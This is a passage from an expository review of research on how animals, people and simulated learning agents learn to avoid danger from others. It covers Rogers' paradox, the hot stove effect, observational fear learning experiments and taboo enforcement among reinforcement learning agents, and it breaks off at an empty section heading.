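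Advice also made agents explore less. In a traffic simulation with pairs of connected crossings, taking advice raised the evolutionary agents' average score from 0.23 to 0.25 but lowered the best score from 0.33 to 0.30. Groups that mixed different kinds of learner didn't gain the most from communicating, although Nunes had expected them to. He thinks this is mainly because the agents were already close to the best possible performance in most settings where they could communicate. Trust weights reappeared after 2017 in deep reinforcement learning.

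### When copying pays

While computer scientists were testing what agents should share, biologists and anthropologists were studying when an animal should copy others. Kevin Laland's 2004 list of possible strategies included "copy when asocial learning is costly", where asocial learning means learning from one's own experience. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had shown in a 1995 model that natural selection favours learning from others under this condition. The condition clearly holds for an animal that might get eaten while learning about predators on its own.

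This explains why individuals copy, but in 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers found that copying may not make a population better off.

In a simplified version of his argument, the right behaviour is worth 10 points. Individual learners always find it but lose 2 points in learning it, so they end up with 8. Copiers imitate a random member of the previous generation without losing any points. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the world changes and everything the previous generation knew becomes wrong.

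The first copier almost certainly imitates an individual learner, so it is right 90% of the time and averages 9 points. Copiers therefore have more offspring and become more common. But as they do, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be several generations old. If p is the share of copiers and q is the chance that a copier is right, then in the long run

q = 0.9[(1 − p) + pq]

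When copiers make up 56% of the population, q has fallen to 0.8 and copiers average 8 points, the same as individual learners. Copiers then stop spreading because they no longer have an advantage. The whole population also averages 8, as it did before anyone copied. This result, in which copying spreads without benefiting the population, is known as Rogers' paradox.

Making learning more dangerous does not change this. If injuries increase the average loss per individual learner from 2 points to 6, individual learners average 4 points, and copiers spread until they make up about 93% of the population. Far fewer individuals get hurt while learning, but the copiers are right only 40% of the time, so they also average 4 points.

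The paradox depends on each individual being either a learner or a copier. An agent that copies but also uses its own experience to correct what it copied can avoid passing on outdated information. Most animals and reinforcement learners can do both, and so could the agents in the first of these simulations where choices could be fatal.

### A population whose choices can kill

Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, simulated a population of 100 agents over 50,000 steps. At each step, every agent chose one of ten options, which could stand for foods or places to look for food. Each option gave a fixed reward between 0 and 20, but in some runs the reward of a random option occasionally changed.

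Up to seven of the ten options were dangerous. An agent that chose a dangerous option died with probability 0.5 and otherwise collected the reward as usual. Agents also had a 2% chance of dying at each step from other causes, so an agent that avoided every danger would live 50 steps on average. The survivors' offspring replaced the dead, and agents that had collected more reward were more likely to reproduce.

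All agents learned from their own rewards with the simple update rule and a learning rate of 0.3, starting from a value of 10 for every option. This could not teach them about the dangers, because an agent that chose a dangerous option either died and learned nothing, or survived and learned only whether the reward was high or low. With seven dangerous options, a newborn agent that knew nothing had a 35% chance of dying on its first choice.

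Mutations could give agents three other ways to avoid danger.

With observational learning, an agent made its own choice at each step and then watched one randomly chosen member of the population. It updated its values with the other agent's reward, using the same learning rate of 0.3 as for its own rewards. If the other agent died, the observer counted the outcome as −1000.

In parental learning, an agent passed all its current values to its offspring at birth. The researchers call the combination of observational and parental learning "advanced social learning".

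The third was preparedness, an inherited bias for or against each option. Ten genes, one for each option, started at 0, and a mutation could raise or lower any of them by up to 20. An agent chose each option with a probability proportional to e^(Q + P), where Q is the learned value and P is the bias. If every option had a learned value of 10 and only one had a bias, of −15, an agent would choose that option about once in 29 million times.

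In the simulation, preparedness can keep an agent away from an option before the agent has learned anything. The monkey experiments found a somewhat different bias, which affected what the monkeys learned from watching. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that preparedness can be modeled in other ways.

### One observed death

Suppose an observer has a value of 10 for an option and sees another agent die from choosing it. The new value is

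10 + 0.3(−1000 − 10) = −293

If the observer then sees other agents repeatedly choose the same option and get the maximum reward of 20, the value rises to −199, −133, −87, −55, −33, −17, −6 and, after the eighth reward, 2. Even then the observer would hardly ever choose the option, because choices depend on the difference between values and the other options are probably worth 10 or more. It takes ten rewards for the value to rise above 10.

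The observer would not choose the option itself, so it would also have to see these rewards go to others. If the option is still dangerous, the chance of seeing eight agents in a row choose it and survive is 1 in 256. One observed death is therefore enough to keep an observer away from a real danger for a long time.

Observers see few deaths, though. If one of the 100 agents died from a dangerous choice at every step, an observer would have about a 1% chance per step of seeing the death, or roughly 40% over 50 steps. An agent that only observes also has to survive its first choice without having seen any deaths. Parental learning solves both problems by passing on knowledge of the deaths that earlier generations saw.

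### Which strategies spread

Every population started with only asocial learners. The researchers ran the main simulations 100 times in each setting, both with and without the genes for preparedness.

| Dangerous environment | Without preparedness | With preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards never change | Parental or advanced social learning, usually one or the other in a given run | Weaker selection for social learning; advanced social learners do not consistently beat asocial ones |
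| Rewards change | Advanced social learning | Advanced social learning tends to do best |
| The dangerous option itself changes | Advanced social learning clearly dominates | Advanced social learning clearly dominates |

Observational learning alone generally did badly in dangerous environments where rewards were fixed or changed slowly. With parental learning alone, parents could pass on only which options had given high rewards, because an agent that met a fatal outcome died before it could tell its offspring about it. Advanced social learners learned about deaths by observation and preserved that information through inheritance.

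Preparedness evolved reliably even where advanced social learning became dominant. Agents with preparedness died from dangerous options far less often but generally collected less reward. As the number of dangerous options increased, the strongest biases towards an option grew almost in proportion, while the strongest biases against an option stayed about the same. When most options are deadly, evolution apparently produces a strong attraction to a safe option more easily than an aversion to each of the others.

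A strong attraction to one option can also keep an agent from finding a better one. Suppose agents evolve a bias of +15 towards a safe option when its reward is 18, and the reward later falls to 2. An agent that has learned the new reward still rates the option at 2 + 15 = 17, compared with 10 for an option it has never tried. It will try something else less than 1% of the time, even if another safe option now gives a reward of 20.

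Lindström and colleagues also simulated populations in which all agents used the same strategy, to see which strategy preparedness harmed most. Asocial learners generally gained from preparedness because they had no other way to avoid the dangerous options. Advanced social learners lost the most reward when rewards changed, unless the environment was extremely dangerous. They already knew about the dangers, so the bias mostly hindered them.

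In the runs where the dangerous option could change, it did so with a probability of 0.001, or about once in 20 average lifetimes. Preparedness contributed little in these runs because evolution could not keep up with the changes. The runs had only one dangerous option at a time. With more than one, the whole population died out.

### Assumptions that favour social learning

Lindström and colleagues call their version of social learning a "best case scenario". Its observers never make mistakes about which option another agent chose or what it received. Watching takes no time or effort, and parents pass on their values perfectly. Real observers sometimes attribute the danger to the wrong object, as two of Cook and Mineka's monkeys did.

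The model also has no dishonest agents. Observers see the actual reward, so an agent can't pretend to have been hurt to keep a good option for itself. It would have little reason to do so, because an option gives the same reward however many agents choose it. If agents had to share the reward, they would gain less from copying a popular choice and more from scaring others away from it.

The researchers also chose to count a death as a reward of −1000. No observer in the model has ever died, so it could not have learned from its own experience that death is 50 times as bad as the best reward is good. If a death counted as a reward of 0 instead, as it might appear in a log, it would lower a value of 10 only to 7. A single observed reward of 20 would then raise the value to 10.9.

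Most important, every death is visible, because the model removes dead agents only after observers have learned from them. Real deaths often happen out of sight, and a predator does not usually leave behind a body that shows what went wrong.

### When nobody sees the deaths

Suppose a dangerous option kills half of the agents that choose it and gives the others a reward of 20, while the best safe option gives 12. If ten agents choose the dangerous option, five die out of sight and five return with 20 each. An observer that watches the five survivors raises its estimate of the dangerous option's value from 10 to 18.3. If it has already learned that the safe option gives 12, it will now choose the dangerous one more than 99% of the time. An agent that had never watched others and had learned nothing about any of the options would choose it only 10% of the time.

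Social learning has therefore made the observer less safe. Its observations were accurate, but they included only survivors. Similarly, the lucky traffic-light agents gave bad advice because their good scores came from never having encountered the problem.

Seeing a death helps observers only briefly. Under the model's update rule, it keeps the value of this option below its starting point of 10 until the observer has seen about ten survivors. The value is below 10 more than 99% of the time if observers see every death, about 61% of the time if they see one death in ten, and about 10% of the time if they see one in a hundred. The −1000 is so large that the option would look bad on average even if observers saw only one death in a hundred, but with a learning rate of 0.3, the effect of each death fades long before they see the next one.

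Observers could do better by counting how many agents entered a place and how many came out. A penguin at the water's edge can learn from another penguin that dives in and never resurfaces, but only if it notices that the other is missing. The simulated agents could not learn this way because each watched one agent for one step and kept no record of which agents were still alive.

Preparedness can evolve even when no agent sees another die, because agents with a bias towards a deadly option die more often and leave fewer offspring. Lindström and colleagues did not simulate hidden deaths, but their asocial learners were in much the same position, and preparedness protected them. However, preparedness takes many deaths to evolve and works only if the same thing stays dangerous for many generations. None of the model's mechanisms would protect agents from a danger that is both new and unseen.

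## Avoidance that persists after the danger has gone, 2001 to 2025

In the simulation by Lindström, Selbing and Olsson, an agent that had seen another die from choosing an option returned to it only after seeing others rewarded for choosing it many times. If every other agent had avoided the option too, the agent would have seen no rewards from it and would have avoided it for the rest of its life, even if the danger had disappeared.

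### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this persistent avoidance the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, not even a cold one (*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*).

An agent can also keep avoiding a good option after bad luck with it. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) had people choose between a safe option worth about 150 points and a risky one that gave 50 points 70% of the time and 550 points 30% of the time. The risky option was better in the long run, averaging 200 points.

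Suppose 100 agents start with the correct values, 200 for the risky option and 150 for the safe one. Each agent always takes the option with the higher value and learns at a rate of 0.5. All 100 begin with the risky option. About 70 of them get 50 points, and its value falls to

200 + 0.5(50 − 200) = 125

These agents switch to the safe option and never return, because an agent corrects only the value of the option it has just chosen. The other 30 get 550 points, which raises their value for the risky option to 375, but two bad results in a row lower it to 131, below the safe option's 150, and they switch too. Since the value can never rise above 550, three bad results in a row always push it below 150. Every agent has such a run sooner or later, so all 100 end up with the option that pays 50 points less on average.

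An agent corrects the opposite mistake by acting on it. An agent that thinks the safe option is worth 300 chooses it, gets 150 and lowers its estimate. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose a disappointing option less often but don't give it up completely.

Slower learning helps. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes four bad results in a row to drive an agent away at the start, which happens to 24% of agents instead of 70%. Exploring more also helps. For agents that choose by the softmax formula, Denrell worked out in 2007 when the bias takes over. In a task where the safe option always pays 1 and the risky one pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a lone learner comes to prefer the safe option if

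α(β + 1) > 2

Here α is the learning rate and β is the agent's sensitivity to differences in value. An agent with a learning rate of 0.5 falls into the trap if its sensitivity is above 3. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 falls into it only if its sensitivity is above 19.

Denrell and March point out that slow, imprecise or forgetful learning also makes agents more likely to persist with options that really are bad. The Pong program that kept forgetting its penalty had this problem.

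Denrell's research summary, *Hot Stove Effect*, describes signs of the same bias outside the laboratory. Managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered similar shocks later took on less debt and invested less. People also underestimate how trustworthy others are, because those who expect to be cheated avoid the dealings that could prove them wrong.

### Traditions that need no punishment

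The hot stove effect begins with a bad experience, but Lindström and Olsson found in *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning* (2015) that the threat of one can be enough when people copy each other. Lindström's doctoral thesis, *Socially dependent avoidance learning* (2014), gives an earlier account of the same experiments.

In the first experiment, 25 people watched someone choose between two pictures, A and B, without seeing what followed. That person always chose A. The participants then chose between the same pictures 20 times themselves. The experimenters told them that their choices might bring electric shocks, but no shock ever came. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Psychological explanation to how traditions are created* (2015), the participants chose A more than 95% of the time.

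When the experimenters promised points towards winning cinema tickets instead of threatening shocks, but never gave any, participants chose A only 60% of the time. In a third version, shocks came at random whichever picture participants chose, and copying fell below 70%.

Lindström and Olsson explain the high rate of copying by treating the absence of an expected punishment as a reward. Suppose a participant expects −0.5 from each of two pictures, A and B, and chooses A. No punishment follows, so the outcome is 0 and the prediction error is +0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of A rises to −0.4 while B stays at −0.5. Each unpunished choice of A raises its value further, so the participant has no reason to try B.

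When participants are promised a reward, getting nothing has the opposite effect. A participant who chooses A expecting +0.5 and gets nothing lowers the value of A to 0.4. B is still at 0.5 and now looks better, so the participant tries it. Random shocks weaken the habit in a similar way, because the participant learns that A offers no protection.

In the fourth experiment, the habit passed down a chain. Ten people watched the original demonstrator choose A and then made their own choices under threat of shock. Ten more each watched one of those people, and so on. After five generations, participants still chose A 95% of the time, although no one in the chain had ever received a shock for choosing B.

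The experiments on people tested only an arbitrary tradition in this way, so the researchers used a simulation to compare it with a useful one. Choosing B carried a 0.5% chance of punishment in one run and none in another. Each of 100 agents watched another agent make 20 choices and then made 20 of its own, while newcomers that knew nothing gradually replaced the older agents. Even with the 0.5% risk, about 90% of agents that chose B 20 times would escape punishment, so few could discover the danger for themselves. A tendency to copy, combined with the reward of escaping punishment, could sustain a tradition of avoiding B whether or not B was dangerous.

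The people in the chain thought they were watching someone who was trying to avoid shocks, so that person's steady preference for A was reasonable evidence that A was safe. Copying also had no downside, since both pictures were harmless. A harder test of the tradition would be to make A slightly worse and see how many generations kept choosing it.

### Second-hand fears and later choices

Lindström, Golkar and colleagues (2019), in *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans*, tested what happens when a fear does have a downside. In three experiments with 120 participants in all, people first learned that one of two neutral pictures was dangerous. One group learned this by getting electric shocks, one by watching a film of someone else getting shocked, and one by being told.

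All the participants then chose repeatedly between the two pictures, trying to get as few shocks as possible. For half of them, the picture they had learned to fear was also the riskier choice, so their earlier learning helped. For the other half, it was the safer choice. Karolinska Institutet's *Social threat learning influences our decisions* (2019) reports that participants kept avoiding the picture they feared even when doing so led to more shocks. Fears learned from the film or from words affected choices as strongly as fears learned from first-hand shocks.

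The hot stove effect alone does not explain this well. The simulated agents that gave up the risky option were getting acceptable results from the safe one, so they had no reason to switch back. Lindström's misled participants, however, were getting shocks from the picture they preferred. Those shocks should have made the feared picture look better by comparison, so something must have slowed the correction.

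A fear could affect a choice in at least two ways. It could give the feared picture a low starting value, which experience would then correct. Or it could add a separate penalty every time the person chooses, and experience might not remove that penalty. Lindström and colleagues fitted computational models to the choices and concluded that observed and instructed fears work through different mechanisms.

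Earlier experiments in Lindström's thesis suggest that a separate penalty can persist. Participants made 70 choices between two pictures, one of which showed something people already tend to fear. In one experiment, the pictures showed a snake and a flower. One picture brought a shock 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these rates swapped halfway through. The bias against snakes helped participants when the snake was the more dangerous picture but hindered them when it was the safer one. Always avoiding the snake during the 35 choices when it was safer would result in about 25 shocks, compared with about 10 for always choosing it.

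The best-fitting model reduced the value of the snake at the moment of choice without changing the learning process. Guns had as strong an effect as snakes, as they did in one of the conditioning experiments that Ohman and Mineka reviewed. When Lindström asked other people where their bad impressions came from, their answers suggested that the dislike of snakes and guns came at least partly from family, friends, news and popular culture.

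### Mixing what others suffered with one's own experience

Kang, Golkar and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Impact of Pavlovian Observational Learning on Decision Making*, scanned the brains of 44 people to study fears learned by observation. As in the standard experiment, participants first watched a film in which only one of two pictures came with shocks. They then chose between the pictures and could get shocks themselves. At first, the film matched the real risks for half the participants and was misleading for the other half. Halfway through the choices, the risks of the two pictures swapped.

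Participants whose film matched the risks did better at first, and the advantage shrank after the swap. In a control condition with the same pictures but no film of shocks, Kang and colleagues did not find this pattern. The model that explained the choices best gave each picture a combined value, which can be written as

V = wP + (1 − w)Q

where P is the value learned from the film, Q is the value learned from the participant's own shocks, and w is the weight on the film.

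Suppose the film has taught someone that the blue picture is worth −0.8 and the yellow one 0. Their own shocks have since taught them that blue is worth −0.3 and yellow −0.7, so blue is now the better choice. If the film's values get a weight of w = 0.5, blue comes to −0.55 and yellow to −0.35, and the person still prefers yellow. With w = 0.2, blue comes to −0.40 and yellow to −0.56, and the person prefers blue. In this example, the person makes the wrong choice whenever w is above one third. w is a kind of trust weight, though it applies to a memory of what someone else suffered and not to a particular peer.

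The scans showed that activity in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region involved in pain and defensive reactions, followed participants' prediction errors as they watched the demonstrator. Participants in whom activity followed these errors more strongly also gave the film more weight later, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation is moderate and the sample was small, and it does not show that activity in this region causes people to rely on the film.

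### Taking the long way round

Needless avoidance more often wastes time or effort than leads to electric shocks. Mueller, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans*, measured the effort in steps. In an online experiment, 89 people watched films of a man wearing headphones and looking at a yellow or a blue doorbell. He usually reacted to an unpleasant sound when the doorbell was one colour, and nothing happened when it was the other.

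About a day later, after seeing some of the films again, participants made 20 trips across a grid of 64 squares. A fence with two doors blocked the way. The door with the feared doorbell was on the shortest route, which took seven or eight steps, and the route through the other door took at least one more step. Participants wore headphones and had been told they might hear an unpleasant sound, but none played.

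On the first trip, 52% of participants took the longer route through the safe door and about 32% went through the feared one. Most of the rest tried both. Participants who had reported more discomfort at the feared doorbell avoided its door more, and people used that door more often when the trip was longer. Participants took fewer steps as the 20 trips went on. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people were losing their fear, getting used to the grid or growing tired of clicking.

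Thirteen of the 89 participants never used the feared door, so they could not learn from their own trips that it was silent. Each made at least 20 unnecessary clicks. The extra effort was so small that they had little reason to try the door, which may be why many needless precautions persist. But the study had no comparison group that skipped the films, so some people might have taken the longer route anyway.

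### Watching someone stay calm

A person who avoids something out of fear can still learn that it is safe by watching someone else approach it. The usual way to remove a learned fear is extinction, in which a person meets the feared thing repeatedly without being harmed until the fear fades, but the fear often returns.

In *Other People as Means to a Safe End* (2013), Golkar and colleagues compared ordinary extinction with vicarious extinction, in which people who had learned a fear watched someone else experience the feared thing safely. Watching reduced the fear more than ordinary extinction did and prevented it from returning. This effect depended on seeing that the other person was safe, not merely on having someone else present.

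However, the experiment measured fear, not whether people went back to something they had been avoiding. Vicarious extinction could also remove a fear that is justified. If a place harms one visitor in 100, there is an 82% chance that someone who watches 20 visits will see nobody harmed, just as they would if the place were safe.

### How a group can correct its members

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier asked whether people could escape the hot stove effect with even less information. In their model, agents see which options the others chose but not the rewards they received. If most agents have wrongly given up on the risky option, copying the majority seems likely to make the avoidance worse.

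An agent in the model chooses the risky option with probability

P = (1 − σ)A + σS

A is the probability that the agent would choose it from its own experience alone. S is the pull of the group, and the copying weight σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that pull counts. The pull is

S = R^θ / (R^θ + N^θ)

where R is the number of agents that last chose the risky option and N is the number that chose the safe one. If the conformity exponent θ is 1, the pull is simply the share of the group that took the risk. A larger θ exaggerates the majority.

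Suppose two agents in a group of ten still choose the risky option. A disappointed agent acting alone would return to it only 3% of the time. With θ = 1, the group's influence equals the share of agents choosing the risky option, 0.2. If the agent gives that influence a weight of σ = 0.3, its probability of choosing the risky option rises to 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 8%. Following the group makes the agent try the risky option more often, even though most of the group avoids it, because the group as a whole still chooses it more often than the agent would alone.

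Some of the agents that return get 550 points and stay for a while. That raises the share of the group taking the risk, which brings back more of the disappointed agents. Once most of the group takes the risk, conformity reinforces that choice, which is the better one.

With θ = 4, the same two risk-takers have almost no influence. The pull of the group falls to 0.004, and the disappointed agent returns only about 2% of the time, less than it would alone. Strong conformity combined with a high copying weight can therefore keep a group on whichever option was more popular at the start. If agents only copy, their own experience no longer affects their choices.

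Toyokawa and Gaissmaier then tested the idea on 585 people, 185 alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. Each person made 70 choices, and those in groups saw how many members had picked each option in the previous round. In three of the four tasks, a risky option was best on average. In the fourth, the risky option gave 50 or 220 points and averaged 101, compared with 150 for the safe option.

People in groups relied on others only a little, with an average copying weight between 0.08 and 0.12. Those who copied more took more risks. When Toyokawa and Gaissmaier ran simulations with the values they estimated from these people, groups took the good risks more often than lone learners did. But most participants did not switch to the risky option. The researchers think this was because people copied too little and learned too slowly to suffer much from the hot stove effect.

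Copying was also associated with more risk-taking in the task where the risk was not worth taking. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier argue that this matters little in practice, because riskier options often yield more. That may be true of investments or feeding sites, but it is a poor assumption about hazards. The worst result in their experiment was a gain of 50 points. If it were death, a group that kept drawing its members back to an option they had sensibly abandoned would harm them.

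### Poisonous berries and a pointless taboo

A group can also teach its members what to avoid by punishing them. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to turn what an agent sees into actions. Each population had 12 agents, and eight at a time foraged for coloured berries in a simulated world.

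An agent earned 4 points for each berry it ate. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, after which each new berry earned 1 point instead of 4. An agent that ate a berry every five steps would eat about 20 more in that time, so it would have little chance of working out which one had poisoned it. Agents that had only their own experience to learn from never learned to avoid the poisonous berries.

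In a second condition, the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent ate it, the others saw that agent change colour and could fire a beam at it. The beam took 35 points from the offender, nearly the value of nine berries, and earned the agent that fired it 15. An agent lost 20 points if it hit another that had broken no taboo. The punishment usually came much sooner than the poison's effects, so agents could connect it to the berry. They learned to avoid the poison, and the group earned more in total even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

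In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a tradition in parts of Latin America of adding ash to the pot when cooking maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. Most people who follow the tradition benefit from it without being able to explain what it is for.

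A third condition added a taboo on a harmless berry, with the same punishment. Although this taboo cost agents a source of food and made them spend time on needless punishment, groups with both taboos spent less time poisoned and earned more in the middle of training than groups with only the useful one. Later in training, the difference in earnings was no longer statistically significant.

Köster and colleagues explain the result by the order in which agents learn. Before the taboo can protect anyone, some agents have to become good at spotting offenders, chasing them and hitting them with the beam. Until then, an agent that eats the poisonous berry often goes unpunished and learns nothing. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, so agents get more practice at punishing them. Chasing an offender takes the same skills whichever berry it ate, so practice on the pointless taboo improves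 enforcement of the useful one, although agents still have to learn to avoid each colour of berry separately.

To check this, the researchers took agents out of their groups at various stages of training, switched off their learning and put each one in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with both taboos punished the marked agent more readily and avoided the poisonous berry more. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in early training also spent much less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). In the 15 populations with both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

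The researchers chose which berries were forbidden, so the agents did not have to invent the taboos or agree on them. The researchers also marked every offender correctly and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. The experiment therefore shows how a group can learn to enforce a correct warning supplied by someone else, but not how the group would find the correct warning itself.

The agents also cannot easily find out that one taboo is pointless. Eating either berry brings the same mark and the same punishment, so an agent that has never connected the poison to its cause cannot tell them apart. The mistake loses them little food because the standard version in the 2020 paper has 24 kinds of berry, and a taboo on one harmless kind rules out only about 4% of them. Forbidding half the harmless berries would give agents even more practice at punishing, but they would lose far more food.

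## How the source of a warning changes what is learned, 2013 to 2026

Most of the observers described so far knew little about the demonstrator beyond what they saw on film. Outside the laboratory, people often know whether the person who got hurt is clumsy, a rival or their mother. A good learner would use this knowledge only to judge how reliable the source is.

How much the source of a warning matters depends on what the observer can see. If the observer sees only the demonstrator's choice, the demonstrator's skill matters a great deal, because the choice is worth copying only if the demonstrator knows something the observer doesn't. If the observer also sees the outcome, skill hardly matters, because a stove that burns a careless cook would burn a careful one too. In most of the human experiments described below, observers could tell when the demonstrator got a shock, so an ideal learner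 would have learned roughly the same amount from every demonstrator.

### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

People can come close to this ideal when they know nothing about the demonstrator in advance. *Learning From the Behaviors and Experiences of Others* (Selbing, 2017) describes a 2014 experiment in which participants chose between two pictures to avoid shocks, after watching a skilled or an unskilled demonstrator do the same. They copied only the skilled demonstrator's choices but learned from both demonstrators' outcomes.

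People did less well when experimenters told them how skilled the demonstrators were. In *Beliefs about Others' Abilities Alter Learning from Observation*, Selbing and Olsson (2017) had 43 people make 80 choices between pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair brought a shock 20% of the time and the other 80% of the time. Before each choice, participants watched a demonstrator choose and heard a sound if the demonstrator got a shock. Each participant watched two demonstrators, which were really computer programs. One learned quickly and chose the safer picture 81% of the time, and the other chose at random. The experimenters told 22 participants that both demonstrators were good at the task and the other 21 that both were bad.

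Participants who thought the demonstrators were bad at the task made worse choices, but the demonstrators' actual skill made no significant difference. These participants were also less accurate in estimating how many shocks the demonstrators had received. Their pupils widened less just before a demonstrator chose, which suggests they were paying less attention.

Paying less attention to a demonstrator described as unskilled was a mistake even when the description was true. In a block of eight trials, the skilled demonstrator chose the worse picture only about 1.5 times on average, while the random one chose each picture about four times and so revealed slightly more about the risks. Selbing and Olsson suggest that people were applying a rule that works better in other settings. For example, someone learning to build a chair will learn very little from watching a person join pieces of wood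 at random.

Songbirds seem to need a skilled demonstrator. In *Learning auditory discriminations from observation is efficient but less robust than learning from experience*, birds watched other birds learn which sounds came before an unpleasant puff of air. Nine birds that had watched experts then needed a median of 900 trials to learn the task, compared with 6,700 for five birds that had watched novices. The novices escaped on about 46% of the trials with a puff and 40% of those without one, so their escapes were only 1.15 times as common when there was danger and were nearly worthless as warnings. The novices were also hit by more than half the puffs, but the observers made little use of this, if they noticed it.

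A demonstrator can also be unreliable because they are frightened of everything. In another experiment Selbing describes, some demonstrators acted anxious when they saw either the dangerous picture or the safe one. Observers learned to tell the pictures apart just as well from these demonstrators as from calmer ones, presumably because they also saw which picture brought the shocks.

### Race and football teams

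In *Social learning of fear and safety is determined by the demonstrator's racial group*, Golkar, Castro and Olsson (2015) found in two experiments that people learned more from a demonstrator of their own race than from one of another race, both when learning that something was dangerous and when learning that it was safe.

In *The interplay of social group biases in social threat learning*, Golkar and Olsson (2017) tested whether a shared loyalty could override this bias in 95 white Swedish football supporters. Participants watched a film of a man who got shocks when a picture of a snake appeared but not when a picture of a spider did. The man was white in some films and Black in others. The experimenters told about half the participants that he supported their team and the rest that he supported a rival. Nothing in the film showed his team, so any effect of the team had to come from what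 the experimenters had said.

When the man was white, participants who thought he supported their own team later reacted more strongly to the snake than to the spider. Those who thought he supported the rival team reacted about equally to both, as if they had learned nothing. The difference between the two groups was large (0.9 standard deviations). When the man was Black, his team made no difference, and participants overall reacted more strongly to the snake than to the spider.

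White participants learned from a Black demonstrator but apparently not from a white rival, so a simple preference for one's own race can't explain the result. Golkar and Olsson think people categorised the demonstrator by race first and considered his team only if he was white.

The participants who watched a white rival may have learned about the danger without showing it, just as Bandura's children had learned an attack but held back from copying it. All the groups reacted similarly during the film, and the differences appeared only in the first three showings of each picture afterwards. Skin responses can't show whether these participants had learned more than they expressed, and the experiment did not include a choice in which ignoring the rival would have led to a shock.

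### Status and empathy

People might learn more from high-status demonstrators, whom they assume to be skilled, or from low-status demonstrators, for whom they feel more sympathy. Pan, Vinding and colleagues (2023), in *A Brain‐To‐Brain Mechanism for Social Transmission of Threat Learning*, tested both predictions on 60 people. A maths contest led half of them to believe they ranked above the demonstrator and the other half to believe they ranked below. Everyone then watched a film of the demonstrator getting shocks with one of two pictures, while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. Each of the three demonstrators appeared higher in status to some observers and lower to others.

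Afterwards, participants had stronger skin and pupil responses to the dangerous picture than to the safe one, and the demonstrator's status made no significant difference. Pan and colleagues then fitted a reinforcement learning model to the skin responses. In the model, people who had watched a lower-status demonstrator learned faster about the dangerous picture than about the safe one, while people who had watched a higher-status demonstrator learned faster about the safe one. Those who had watched a lower-status demonstrator also started the test with a larger difference between the values of the two pictures.

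The fitted learning rates support the sympathy prediction only weakly, because they come from the same skin responses that showed no effect of status in a direct comparison. If status does matter here, its effect on how strongly people react is probably small.

Sympathy itself has a clearer effect when experimenters manipulate it. In *Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy*, one group of observers was told to try to feel more for a person getting shocks, a second was told to try to feel less, and a third received no instructions. The first group later had the strongest skin responses to the dangerous cue, especially its members who were generally more empathetic.

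It is less certain whether naturally empathetic people learn more without such instructions. Williams, Schanck and colleagues (2017) found that they did, in *Empathy Modulates Vicarious Fear Learning*. Williams and Conway (2019) tested 150 students in *Empathy Does Not Amplify Vicarious Threat Learning*. The students learned the fear, but the more empathetic ones did not learn it more strongly.

Attention may explain part of the effect of empathy, as it seems to explain the effect of described skill. In the hypnosis experiment by Müllner-Huber and colleagues, participants looked more at the demonstrator's face when it had been suggested to them that they strongly shared the demonstrator's feelings. Looking more would make a painful event more noticeable and more unpleasant, but it would not make the demonstrator more reliable.

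### Mothers and strangers

*Vicarious conditioned fear acquisition and extinction in child–parent dyads*, the experiment with 83 children, found similar skin responses whether a parent or a stranger had received the shocks. This was so even though a child has good reason to take a parent's fear seriously, since parents usually know the child's surroundings and want to protect the child. However, children whose bodily arousal followed their parent's more closely showed more fear.

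Reynolds and Oskis (2025), in *The Role of Caregiver Attachment in Vicarious Fear Learning in Children*, asked whether the quality of a child's relationship with a caregiver affects how the child learns fear from others. They ran two experiments, each with 38 children aged 7 to 10. The children saw pictures of three unfamiliar Australian animals (the quokka, the quoll and the cuscus), each always paired with a different expression: frightened, happy or neutral. The faces belonged to strangers in the first experiment and to the child's mother in the second.

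Children in both experiments came to believe that the animal shown with the frightened face was more dangerous. The researchers then invited them to put a hand into boxes that supposedly contained the animals. After seeing strangers' faces, 13 children reached into the feared animal's box and 17 into the neutral animal's. After seeing their mothers' faces, 10 reached into the feared animal's box and 26 into the neutral one's. This suggests the mothers' expressions influenced the children more, but the two experiments used children from different schools.

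In a study by Reynolds and Oskis, children placed a toy figure representing themselves on a model nature reserve. Those who reported less trust in their mothers put the figure further from the animal that had seemed to frighten the mother, with a correlation of 0.35. If trust in a mother worked like a trust weight, the more trusting children would have stayed further away. The researchers had predicted their result, because psychologists think a secure relationship makes children less fearful in general. A questionnaire about trust between mother and child measures whether the child feels supported, not whether the child thinks the mother is right about the animal.

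The evidence for this is weak, though. Reynolds and Oskis tested many combinations of parent, animal and questionnaire scale on a small sample, so some correlations would probably appear by chance. They also interpret their results inconsistently. High scores on the questionnaire mean a poorer relationship, and children with higher scores for their mothers tended to reach more slowly into the feared animal's box, but the paper describes the slower children as having stronger relationships with their mothers.

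### Reliability and bias

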